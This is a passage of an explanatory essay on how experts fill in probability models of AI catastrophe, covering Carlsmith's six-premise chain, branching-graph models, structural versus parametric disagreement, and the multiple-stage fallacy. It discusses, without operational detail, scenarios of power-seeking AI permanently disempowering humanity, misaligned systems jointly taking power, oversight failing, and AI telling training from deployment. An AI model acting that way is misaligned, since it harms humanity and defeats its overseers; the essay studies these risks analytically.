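# Structural and parametric disagreement in expert-filled models of AI catastrophe

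## How experts fill in a model of AI catastrophe

Researchers who try to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) often start by building a model. They list events that would lead to the catastrophe, decide how those events depend on one another, and choose a rule for combining the events' probabilities into an overall probability of catastrophe. Experts, sometimes including the person who built the model, then estimate the probability of each event. Two people who disagree about the overall probability can compare these estimates to see which ones they disagree on. But an expert who thinks the model lists the wrong events can still fill in every estimate, and it is then unclear what the overall probability means.

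A *node* is one event or quantity in a model, such as a company deploying an AI system that seeks power. A *link* connects two nodes when one influences the other. The nodes, the links and the rule for combining them form the model's *causal structure*. A *parameter* is a number that fills a given structure, such as the probability of one step given the steps before it. In the simplest kind of structure, a *pathway decomposition*, the modeller splits the catastrophe into a sequence of steps and multiplies their conditional probabilities.

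### Six premises and a product

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021), then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a pathway decomposition of this kind. He asked how likely it is that, by 2070, AI systems that humans no longer control will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live long enough to see whether his claims were right.

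Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on models of the world, and those models represent the effects of gaining power over people with reasonable accuracy. The first two columns below give his premises and his April 2021 probabilities, and the other two are calculated from those probabilities.

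| By 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product | Probability that the chain first breaks here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| 3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
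| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

The multiplication rests on the chain rule of probability. For two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

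where the bar reads "given". Repeating the step gives the rule for six premises:

P(1 and 2 and … and 6) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5).

This rule is an identity that holds for any events, in any order, whether or not they are independent, so an expert who rejects the model has no reason to reject the rule. But each probability must be conditional on the earlier premises. Carlsmith's 65% for the fourth premise assumes that the first three are true, and he remarks that conditioning on them raises the probability a lot. The unconditional probability, as of 2021, that all of the first four hold is 13.5%. Someone who entered that figure for the fourth premise would count the doubts about the first three twice and end up with a total of about 1%.

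Anyone who wants to change the numbers needs to know the reasons behind them. The 65% on the first premise came from his own forecast of AI progress, which he did not argue for in the report. He doubted the second mainly because collections of specialised systems might do most of the work, so that nobody needs a system that plans and is strategically aware. On the third, he was unsure how hard it would be to remove the tendency to seek power and how often a dangerous system would look safe enough to deploy. On the fourth, he expected warning signs to come first and people to have strong motives to heed them. The fifth premise is much more extreme than the fourth, since it requires humanity to lose power for good, while the fourth requires $1 trillion in damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

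Carlsmith was unsure of his 5% estimate, even though he had designed the model himself. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were fresh in his mind. Multiplying his low-end values for every input gave about 1%, and multiplying his high-end values gave about 40%.

### What the product leaves out

The 5.1% figure is the probability that all six premises are true. It equals the probability of catastrophe only if there are no other routes to catastrophe, and Carlsmith says there are. A developer might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. Someone might accidentally release a system that nobody would have chosen to deploy. A system that falls short of the APS definition might still seek power. The figure is therefore a lower bound, even for the kind of catastrophe he had in mind, and he suggested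 adding a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit all the premises. Modellers sometimes build such an allowance into the model as a *residual branch*, a catch-all node for every route to the outcome not listed elsewhere. Carlsmith's allowance was informal, and he called it "especially unprincipled". It also covered only power-seeking scenarios, so the estimate excludes catastrophes in which AI gives the wrong humans too much power, or in which misaligned systems do fatal harm without seeking power.

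He also knew that the number of steps might affect the answer, and he mentions the criticism that long chains of premises lower the total. As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three premises. He kept the first at 65%. The second combined incentives with the difficulty of building safe systems, and he gave it 35%. The third went straight from deployment to existential catastrophe, and he gave it 20%. The product is 4.6%, close to the original. He did not put much weight on the agreement, since by then he was used to thinking in six steps. Still, the exercise shows that one person with one set of beliefs can draw two different sets of nodes. The modeller chooses which set to send to other experts before anyone has given a probability.

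In May 2022 Carlsmith reported that his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%, but his note gives no new values for the premises. If the first premise, which concerns timing, were certain and everything else stayed the same, the product would be only 7.9%. He must therefore have raised at least one later premise, or his allowance for what the premises miss.

### The timing premise in late 2026

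The first premise has become outdated the fastest. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather use it without human researchers than use the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028.

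Neither milestone is the same as an APS system. But the later one goes well beyond the capability that Carlsmith required, and it is hard to see how AI could do virtually everything that top experts do without planning or some grasp of how power works. Anyone who accepts these forecasts should therefore give the first premise, whose deadline is more than four decades away, a probability close to 100%. Carlsmith invited readers with different forecasts of AI progress to use their own numbers. Substituting this value and leaving the other five alone gives the 7.9% again, with the same six premises and the same rule for combining them.

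The values experts give can change within months. In spring 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for a different milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had not changed much. Less than three months later, the same group shortened them sharply, mainly because of a report by the evaluation organisation METR on the pace of work at the AI company Anthropic. They took the report to imply that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance. When they looked for what had gone wrong in their forecasting model, they considered both bad parameter values and faults in the modelling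 but reached no firm conclusion, so even the people who build a model can find it difficult to tell the two apart.

Changing the timing estimate can also affect the later premises. One of Carlsmith's reasons for not putting the third premise above 40% was that fifty years is a long time to make progress on building safe systems. If APS systems arrive in 2028, most of that time is gone, and the 40% loses some of its support. Early arrival also leaves more time before 2070 for the fourth and fifth premises to come true. The model includes a probability that such systems become feasible by 2070 but no arrival date, so an expert with short timelines has to remember to revise the later probabilities by hand.

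### A graph with several endings

Other modellers have used a branching graph instead of a chain. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) maps the disputed hypotheses this way, with software that can accept probability estimates. It built on a diagram in Cottier and Shah's *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), which shows contested questions as boxes joined by arrows. These include whether the first general AI will behave like a single agent pursuing goals, whether a collection of modular systems outperforms one integrated system, and whether capabilities will jump suddenly or small problems could accumulate into a catastrophe.

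Cottier and Shah were looking for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change an expert's estimate of the final risk. Their map had no probabilities, and they warned that its arrows stood for flows of evidence or loose relations rather than logical implication. They said they had left out premises that people in AI safety mostly accepted, and kept to ideas connected with AI systems working against humans. One reader commented on the post that this excluded deliberate misuse of AI and non-technical questions such as whether AI researchers will be careful by default.

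The MTAIR graph covers more topics. It begins with analogies and general prior beliefs about AI, then turns to possible routes to "high-level machine intelligence", the project's term for very capable general AI, and to how fast such systems might improve. Another part covers whether training could produce a system containing an optimiser with its own aims. Further nodes represent what different programmes of safety research might achieve. These parts all feed into a set of bad outcomes, which the project team's post *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* explains in detail.

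In one group of outcomes, a single project or coalition gains a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to neutralise any opposition, and uses it disastrously. Either the AI or the people directing it may be misaligned. In the other group, nobody gains such an advantage. Many systems may pursue poor stand-ins for what people want until civilisation has gone irreversibly off course, or misaligned systems may build up influence and jointly take power. Or the systems may do what their users ask, while competition between those users destroys most of what anyone values.

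That last route needs no technical failure. In a world that takes it, the third or fourth premise of Carlsmith's model would be false, so that world would fall within the 95% of cases where the catastrophe he describes does not occur. Carlsmith would not have called such a world safe, because he had limited his question to a different danger, but a reader who takes his 5% as the risk from AI in general counts it as safe.

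The graph needs a different combining rule as well. Multiplication still works along each route. The project's builders treat misaligned machine intelligence, for example, as the joint result of three conditions: the technology arrives, nobody aligns it in advance, and nobody manages to correct it afterwards. Where routes exclude one another, their probabilities add. Writing D for the event that some project gains a decisive advantage and C for catastrophe,

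P(C) = P(D) × P(C | D) + P(not D) × P(C | not D).

To use invented figures, if D has a 30% chance of happening, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% if D happens and 10% if it does not, the total chance of catastrophe is (30% × 20%) + (70% × 10%) = 6% + 7% = 13%. A model that included only the route through D would give 6%.

The builders wanted the graph to accommodate people with different views. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, another post from the project, separates fundamental differences from quantitative ones. Two people differ fundamentally if one thinks AI will be aligned by default and the other thinks vanishingly few possible AIs are aligned. The difference is quantitative if one is 50% confident of superintelligence by 2030 and the other is 90% confident that it will not come before 2050. The team planned to enter both kinds as probabilities by default. A disputed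 assumption becomes a node, and an expert's answer sets the weight of each branch. The team also planned to include "meta-uncertainties", such as the reliability of long-range forecasting and their own confidence that they had drawn the graph correctly. A user who doubted the graph's structure could then discount its output.

The graph accommodates much more than a single chain does. An expert who expects many modest systems and an expert who expects one dominant agent can both find their future in it. *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* acknowledges some of the graph's limits: the outcomes are too sharply separated, humanity never recovers from a temporary loss of control, and no world contains a mixture of aligned and misaligned systems. When the builders described their plans for elicitation, they had tried their methods only among themselves.

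The 2019 map let readers answer "defer" as well as yes or no, and a probability cannot record a deferral. Cottier and Shah explain that some people might defer because they think nobody yet understands agency well enough to say whether future AI will be an agent. Entering 50% would misreport these people's view, because it expresses even odds on a question they think is badly posed.

### Parametric and structural disagreement

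Experts are in *parametric disagreement* when they accept the same causal structure but give different numbers. Suppose two people both think Carlsmith's six premises are the right ones and use his probabilities for all but the third. One agrees with his 40% for that premise and the other says 80%. The second person's total is 10.3%, twice the first's, and both know which premise they need to argue about.

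*Structural disagreement* is disagreement over which events, links or combining rule the model should have. Someone who thinks competition between well-behaved systems could ruin the future wants to add an event that Carlsmith left out. A forecaster may want a link from the date advanced AI arrives to the difficulty of alignment. A third critic may accept every event but object that the model goes through them only once, because they expect many developers to each run the risk repeatedly.

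People who argue about AI in public seem to differ over mechanisms as well as numbers. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used a group of language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. It found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagree mainly over forecasts and causal claims. Two guests, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, agree about the present state of the technology, and both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace, with personal AI assistants screening out manipulative AI much as a spam filter screens email. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. LeCun's view could be forced into Carlsmith's model as a low probability on the fifth premise, but Yampolskiy's claim is about the long run and fits badly into any model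 that stops at 2070. The study does not measure how much of the dispute is structural, because two people who disagree over a causal claim may accept the same link and differ only about its strength. It also covers only what guests said on air, which may not be the reasoning that persuaded them.

Two experts could fill in Carlsmith's form identically, with 99%, 95%, 10%, 30%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 1%. The first thinks AI will probably turn out well and would have put the chance of catastrophe at 1% if asked directly. The second puts it at 30%, because she expects humans to cause a catastrophe by competing with each other using AI systems that never disobey anyone. Both have answered every question honestly, and 1% is a fair statement of how likely each thinks Carlsmith's scenario is. But it understates the second expert's estimate of AI catastrophe by a factor of nearly thirty,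 and nothing on the completed forms distinguishes her from the first.

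## What makes a disagreement structural

The expert who fears a race between obedient AI systems objects that the model lacks a route. Other experts may accept every route but object to a step, a link or a definition. A modeller can answer some of these objections by changing a number in the existing model. Other objections require a different model, and it is not always obvious which kind an objection is.

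Statisticians have a formal way of drawing the line. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, writes a model M as a pair,

M = (S, θ),

where S is the set of structural assumptions and θ (theta) is the set of parameters. In a model that predicts how often a part fails at different temperatures, S includes the shape of the curve and θ includes its steepness. The parameters have a meaning only within the chosen structure. Carlsmith's second premise, for instance, has a much lower probability in his three-premise version than in the original, because it covers more there.

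People can also agree on every input and still get different results. In 1980 a working group at Stanford University gave ten leading models of the oil market the same assumptions about supply, demand and economic growth. The price forecasts for 1986, as Draper reports them, averaged $39 a barrel, with a standard deviation of $8 across the models; the actual price was about $13. Because the inputs were the same, the spread in the forecasts came from differences between the models.

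### What an expert can reject

The simplest objection to a model is that it omits a route to catastrophe. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale harms from AI, includes a type of harm in which no single institution is primarily responsible for creating the technology. Such harm need not involve a misaligned system that seeks power, so Carlsmith's chain does not cover it.

A modeller can avoid gaps between categories by sorting every case with yes-or-no questions. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, do this for events that kill all or almost all humans. They first ask whether the deaths resulted from an intent to kill and, if so, whether that intent belonged to a state, another institution, an individual or an AI system. All unintended cases go into a fifth category. Almost no case can fall outside these five categories, but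 the fifth is so broad that an expert would struggle to give it a probability.

An expert may accept a route but think it lacks a step. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument as a set of related claims. One precondition it lists is situational awareness, which means that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment. Carlsmith has no separate premise for this. Someone who thinks dangerous systems must first learn to behave well during testing would want to add one.

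People also disagree about the links between nodes. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examines a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which humanity survives if any one of four safeguards works. Scientific barriers may prevent extremely powerful AI, or people may ban research into it. If it arrives anyway, its goals may keep it from destroying humanity (alignment), or people may reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems (oversight). Grossi points out that people will probably use AI to oversee AI, and that this works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. If alignment failed, many methods of oversight would therefore fail too.

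Two experts may even agree on the events and disagree about how to combine them. Carlsmith's catastrophe requires all six of his premises to be true, whereas any one of the five pathways in Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy is enough to end humanity if people fail to block it. If five events are successive steps to catastrophe, each with a 10% chance given the steps before it, the probability of catastrophe is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. If they are instead independent events, each with a 10% chance, and any one of them is enough, the probability is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

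Disputes about concepts are harder to notice. In the reconstruction by Koçak and colleagues, Yampolskiy equates a guarantee of permanent AI safety with keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a hundred years or more. LeCun's case for optimism requires only that countermeasures keep up with each new threat. If a model had a node called "humans keep control of AI", Yampolskiy might give it a probability near zero and LeCun a high one, partly because they mean different things by control. Speakers on the podcast left about 40% of the definitional premises in their arguments unstated. Carlsmith warns that several of his own concepts are imprecise and could mislead.

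Finally, an expert may reject the outcome. Critch and Tsimerman count deaths, while Carlsmith counts the loss of humanity's long-term potential when AI systems take power. Carlsmith would probably call it a catastrophe if AI systems permanently ruled over a living but powerless humanity, but this would not be an omnicide. If a government used obedient AI systems to kill everyone, that would be an omnicide outside Carlsmith's chain. Neither probability bounds the other, so their average would not be the probability of any specific outcome.

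### Turning an objection into a number

Some of these objections turn into ordinary disagreements about numbers once the expert thinks carefully about what each probability is conditional on. Grossi's link is an example. If each of the four safeguards has a 50% chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the risk is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%.

Grossi then splits the oversight methods equally into those that rely on aligned AI and those that do not. Only the second group can work once alignment has failed, so the chance that oversight succeeds drops from 50% to 25%. The risk becomes

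0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%,

which is half as high again. The formula is the same as before. Its last factor was always the probability that oversight fails given that alignment has failed, and an expert who had thought of the link could have entered 75% from the start. The equal split rests on a controversial principle, that someone with no information should treat the alternatives as equally likely, as Grossi acknowledges. A different split would give a different number, but it would enter the formula in the same place.

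A missing step can disappear in the same way. Suppose AI systems cannot do great damage unless they can tell training from deployment. Then, given the earlier premises,

P(damage) = P(awareness) × P(damage | awareness).

Anyone who gives a probability for the damage has already included the probability of awareness, at least implicitly. Writing awareness out as a separate step changes the total only if the expert had forgotten or misjudged it.

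A missing route needs a new number. Let K be the event that every premise in a chain is true, and let C be the catastrophe. The last premise is that the catastrophe occurs, so K cannot happen without C, and

P(C) = P(K) + P(C and not K) = P(K) + P(not K) × P(C | not K).

The second term cannot be negative, which makes the chain's probability a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe. Take an expert who gives the chain 5% and thinks there is a 30% risk of catastrophe if the chain fails. Her total is

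0.05 + (0.95 × 0.30) = 0.05 + 0.285 = 33.5%.

A form that contains only the chain would record her estimate as 5%. Arguing with her about the steps would barely change her total. If she halved the chain's probability to 2.5% and kept the 30%, her total would fall only to 31.75%.

In the four-safeguard model, the product of 6.25% is an upper bound on the risk rather than a lower bound, as long as any listed safeguard would be enough on its own. It is the probability that all the listed safeguards fail, and humanity might still survive for some reason that nobody has listed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest adding a further layer for "other survival stories". Grossi shows how much the estimate then depends on a guess about that layer. A 50% chance that it works halves the risk to 3.125%. If it contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk is 0.39%.

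Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for putting a number, or even a range, on a catch-all of this kind. That is convincing for possibilities nobody has thought of, but less so when an expert has a particular route in mind, such as a race between obedient systems. She can give reasons for her 30%, and a modeller can replace the residual branch with nodes for the events she describes.

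### What the best parameters cannot fix

Scientists who fit computer models to measurements have a name for the part of the error that no choice of parameters removes. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, developed a method that corrects for the gap between observations and a model's predictions even when its parameters fit as well as possible. They tried it on data from a release of radiation at Tomsk, in Russia. Vaidyanathan, in the slides *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, gives their equation as

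ζ(x) = ρη(x, θ) + δ(x).

Here ζ(x) is what really happens under conditions x, η(x, θ) is the computer model's output with parameters θ, and ρ is a scaling factor. The last term, δ(x), is the *model discrepancy*. In the 33.5% example, the nearest equivalent is the 28.5 percentage points that come from outside the chain. More accurate probabilities for the steps would not account for those points.

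Leaving out the discrepancy also distorts the parameters. *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015) explains that fitting a wrong model produces wrong parameter values, and that more data makes the modeller surer of them. An expert would do something similar if she raised the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises until their product matched her overall estimate, because the individual probabilities would no longer express what she believes.

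Adding a discrepancy term does not solve the problem by itself. In a simple example in *Learning about physical parameters*, the term corrected the predictions within the range of the data, but the analysis recovered the true parameter values only when it also included realistic prior beliefs about the discrepancy. Without those beliefs, the analysis could not use the data to distinguish an error in the parameters from an error in the model. People who model AI catastrophe have no past catastrophes of this kind to fit, so they must estimate the size of their models' discrepancy almost entirely by judgement.

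### Could every structure be a set of numbers?

Listing the events in any order and drawing an arrow from each one to every later one produces a graph that leaves out no links. The chain rule, which is also used to multiply the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises, then gives the probability of any combination of outcomes.

Six yes-or-no events have 64 possible combinations of outcomes. The first event needs one probability, the second needs two (one for each outcome of the first), the third needs four, and so on, for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63. With the right 63 numbers, the graph can represent any joint distribution over the six events, meaning any way of dividing probability among the 64 combinations. Carlsmith's model uses only six of the 63, the ones that apply when every earlier premise is true.

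Leaving an arrow out of a graph like this means assuming that certain probabilities are equal. For example, if no arrow runs from a ban on AI research to the failure of oversight, oversight must be equally likely to fail with or without the ban, once the other earlier events are fixed. A dispute about the arrow is therefore about whether those two probabilities differ. Draper similarly describes structure as a restriction on a much larger space of possible models. For just ten yes-or-no observations, that space has more than 1,000 dimensions. Assuming that the observations are independent and share the same probability of "yes" reduces it to one dimension, the value of that probability.

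This raises the objection that whether something counts as structure or as a parameter may depend only on how the modeller writes the model down. Draper accepts that the same model can often be split into S and θ in more than one way. In one of his examples, the statistician Ronald Fisher analysed Charles Darwin's measurements of plant heights by assuming that the errors followed a bell curve. George Box and George Tiao later replaced this structural assumption with a family of curves whose shape depends on a parameter α, with Fisher's bell curve as the case α = 0.

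The Royal Statistical Society published Draper's paper with comments from other statisticians, who disagreed on this point. John Pratt wrote that structural uncertainty, as Draper used the term, differed from parametric uncertainty "only in analytical form, not in kind or principle". Alan Gelfand and Bani Mallick thought the distinction was more than a matter of words, because nobody can interpret a parameter without knowing the structure it belongs to. Draper agreed with them that the parameter θ should carry a label for its structure. He replied that two models that fit differently shaped curves to the same data may each have a coefficient called β, but the coefficients mean quite different things.

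Pratt's argument does show that a dispute is structural only relative to a particular model. An expert who sees a risk from obedient systems cannot report it on a form that has blanks only for Carlsmith's six premises. If the form also has a blank for the risk if the chain fails, she can report it, and her disagreement becomes parametric. But someone has to think of that blank before the experts see the form. The graph with every possible arrow has the same weakness. It can represent any joint distribution over its six events, but it contains no information about a seventh, and the mathematics does not help anyone choose which events to include.

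### The same numbers, different policies

Pratt also touched on another limitation of the same graph when he noted that "structure" in economics concerns causality, not just a statistical relationship. A joint distribution describes which events tend to occur together, but it does not determine what would happen if somebody intervened to change one of them.

Attempts to ban AI research illustrate the difference. In a scenario that Grossi describes, a frightening incident leads people to attempt a ban, and research loses funding. Powerful AI arrives anyway, mostly by improving itself, and people have only outdated methods to control it. The attempted ban therefore makes oversight more likely to fail. Another expert might say that attempted bans and failures of oversight occur together because people attempt bans only when AI already looks hard to control, and that neither causes the other.

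As an invented example, suppose two experts agree that governments attempt a ban in half of the futures in which powerful AI arrives. They also agree that oversight fails in 80% of the futures with an attempted ban and 40% of those without one, or 60% overall. But the first expert thinks attempting a ban would raise the chance of failure from 40% to 80%, while the second thinks the chance would be 60% either way. Asking them for more probabilities of combinations of these two events would not reveal this disagreement, because they already agree on the whole joint distribution.

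Experts can also disagree when their totals are identical. In another invented example, two experts each put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and the probability that advanced AI will be misaligned at 20%. The first thinks that only misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. The second expects any catastrophe to come from competition between countries, which misalignment makes neither more nor less likely. A new training method then halves the probability of misalignment and affects the risk in no other way.

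| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of misalignment | 20% | 20% |
| Risk if AI is misaligned | 50% | 10% |
| Risk if AI is not misaligned | 0% | 10% |
| Total risk | 10% | 10% |
| Total risk after the new method | 5% | 10% |

For the first expert, the new total is (10% × 50%) + (90% × 0%) = 5%. For the second, it is (10% × 10%) + (90% × 10%) = 10%. The method halves the first expert's estimate of the risk but leaves the second's unchanged. A survey that collected only the original total and the probability of misalignment would show that the experts agree. If it also asked for the risk if AI is not misaligned, the first expert would answer 0% and the second 10%.

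Some surveys do ask about causes. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) collected estimates from language models. These are not a substitute for expert estimates, but they show how the same total can have different explanations. The average estimate was 10.2%. Loss of control over AI was the main cause in 88% of the answers, and competitive pressure in 10%. How much a policy would help also depends on how much of the risk the main cause accounts for. If loss of control accounts for all of a 10% risk, preventing it reduces the risk to zero. If it accounts for six of the ten percentage points, it is still the main cause, but preventing it could leave a risk of 4%.

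## The pessimists' objection that stage-by-stage models understate the risk

Some of those most worried about AI think multiplying probabilities along a chain of steps tends to give far too low a total, even when every expert answers sincerely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. The term covers several complaints, some of which an expert can address by changing the numbers in the model, while others require a different model.

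### Trump's six stages

Yudkowsky described the fallacy in a Facebook post in 2016. His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to about 1.6%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 74% chance of the nomination.

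Yudkowsky's main complaint was that people fail to condition on the earlier steps. The probability that Trump wins the sixth stage should assume he has already won the first five. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had instead pictured Trump as he seemed in August 2015. He thought even people who know the rule find it hard to apply, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than living through one.

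An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Trump is an unusually strong campaigner, in which case he has a 90% chance at each stage. Otherwise he has a 45% chance at each. Someone who ignored what the earlier stages reveal about him would put every stage at

(10% × 90%) + (90% × 45%) = 49.5%,

and multiplying six of these gives about 1.5%. The correct probability of passing all six is

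(10% × 0.9⁶) + (90% × 0.45⁶) = 5.31% + 0.75% = 6.06%,

about four times as high. Four victories would also raise the probability that he is a strong campaigner from 10% to 64%, and his chance of passing the last two stages would then be 59%.

It is less clear that Silver made this mistake. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) quotes him as expecting that, at the end of the race, the party would go to extraordinary lengths to avoid nominating Trump, whom it would find neither reliable nor electable. A forecaster who thinks resistance will grow with each victory can condition properly and still give 50% at the last stage. If Silver reasoned this way, he was wrong about how parties choose their candidates, and more careful conditioning would not have helped. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* makes a narrower criticism than its name suggests. It accepts that a low forecast in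 advance may have been reasonable, but argues that 50% for each of the last two stages, given four victories, probably was not. Trump's nomination alone cannot show that 2% was too low, since unlikely things sometimes happen.

Yudkowsky also complained that people avoid extreme probabilities. If an expert thinks a step has an 80% chance and the modeller splits it into two equally likely parts, each part should get about 89%, because 0.89 × 0.89 is roughly 0.8. But an expert who is comfortable answering 80% may give that figure for both parts, which lowers the total to 64%. Yudkowsky noted that the 74% from the prediction markets required something like 90% for one remaining stage and 80% for the other, which would have sounded overconfident without a market to support it. He added that a motivated sceptic would be tempted to list more stages.

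His remaining complaint was that people overlook alternative routes, and so list a stage as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. He did not think this error was critical to Silver's forecast.

Only this last complaint is structural, meaning that the model lacks a route to catastrophe. The other two are about parameters, because an expert who conditioned properly and was willing to write 97% could put the right numbers into the existing chain. Even the strong-campaigner example needs no extra node, because an expert can account for the hidden cause by entering higher conditional probabilities for the later stages.

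### Is it a fallacy?

The chain rule is a theorem, so multiplying conditional probabilities cannot be a fallacy in itself. The dispute is about how badly people use it. Jeff Kaufman multiplied the probabilities of the many things that must go right for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) to work, and Yudkowsky called his estimate an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. In a reply added to Yudkowsky's post, Kaufman said that his probabilities were already conditional and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was far more likely than the others. He wanted to see more examples of the method, and whether it had been useful, before anyone called it a fallacy.

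A commenter on the same post thought Yudkowsky still had a point. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that freezing someone and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would also make the later steps more likely. Thinking this through for some thirty probabilities is a lot to ask of anyone. But another commenter quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project who recalled its top forecasters using the method all the time. This is only an anecdote, but those forecasters had a record of accurate predictions.

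People may also make the opposite mistake and overestimate the chance that every step in a chain succeeds. Van Gelder (2016), in *The Multi Stage Fallacy and the 10 Lock Problem*, discusses the claim that people fail to multiply when they judge a chain of independent events. Ten independent steps with a 90% chance each have only a 35% chance of all succeeding, but someone who sees ten high numbers may well expect more.

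Carlsmith listed all three complaints in his report as possible biases in his own estimate. He replied that using very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen. A bias in one method does not show that another method is better. He also worried that his estimate might be too high, because his scenario felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future are generally wrong.

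### Soares fills in Carlsmith's premises

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, made this objection directly to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, which includes Carlsmith's replies. Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought it was much higher, and he gave his own off-the-cuff probabilities for the six premises. The last column below divides each of his probabilities by Carlsmith's.

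| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.31 |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 1.25 |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 90% | 2.25 |
| 4. Power-seeking does $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 1.46 |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% | 2.38 |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 1.05 |
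| Product | 5.1% | 69% | 13.4 |

Most of this disagreement is parametric, and the third and fifth premises contribute the most to it. On the third, Soares thought alignment only had to be too hard to solve in the time between one team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one, not harder than any problem people have faced before. Carlsmith expected years of work with systems advanced enough to teach researchers about the real problem, with increasing help from AI tools.

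On the fifth premise, Soares thought that few systems would be capable of a trillion dollars of damage without also being capable of killing everyone. He therefore thought the world would probably get no warning on that scale, and he expected it to waste any warning it did get. He called the coronavirus a $10 trillion warning about pandemics and bet that governments would still not stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that had provoked strong reactions against nuclear power. He also said he had been thinking about revising the premise, because a trillion dollars of damage and humanity's loss of power might be more closely correlated than he had allowed. This is the kind of correction needed to address Yudkowsky's complaint about conditioning.

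The two were answering somewhat different questions. Soares used his own concept of dangerous AI instead of the definition of an APS system. He had in mind AI that could reason long and deeply enough to be extremely dangerous, for instance by designing lethal nanomachines. He recognised that this might have moved some of the disagreement from one premise to another.

Routes to catastrophe that fall outside the six premises explain little of the gap. Soares added some probability for them, mostly for cases in which somebody unintentionally deploys a system that never looked attractive to deploy. Carlsmith doubted that such cases made up close to half the risk from power-seeking AI. Even if they did make up half, his total would only double, to about 10%.

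The number of stages does not explain much of the thirteenfold difference either. Soares gave the three premises in Carlsmith's shorter version 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His total for the six-premise version was 69%, and he took the drop as a sign that he had committed the fallacy himself when he filled in the longer list. But the drop is about a tenth of his estimate, and Carlsmith's own total was slightly higher with six premises than with three.

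The forecasts of late 2026 have widened the gap between Soares's and Carlsmith's totals in percentage points. Soares said most of his hope in the three-premise version came from having more time than he expected. If the first premise is certain and the rest stay the same, his total rises from 77% to 90%, while Carlsmith's rises from 4.6% to 7%.

### Which side gets the conjunctions

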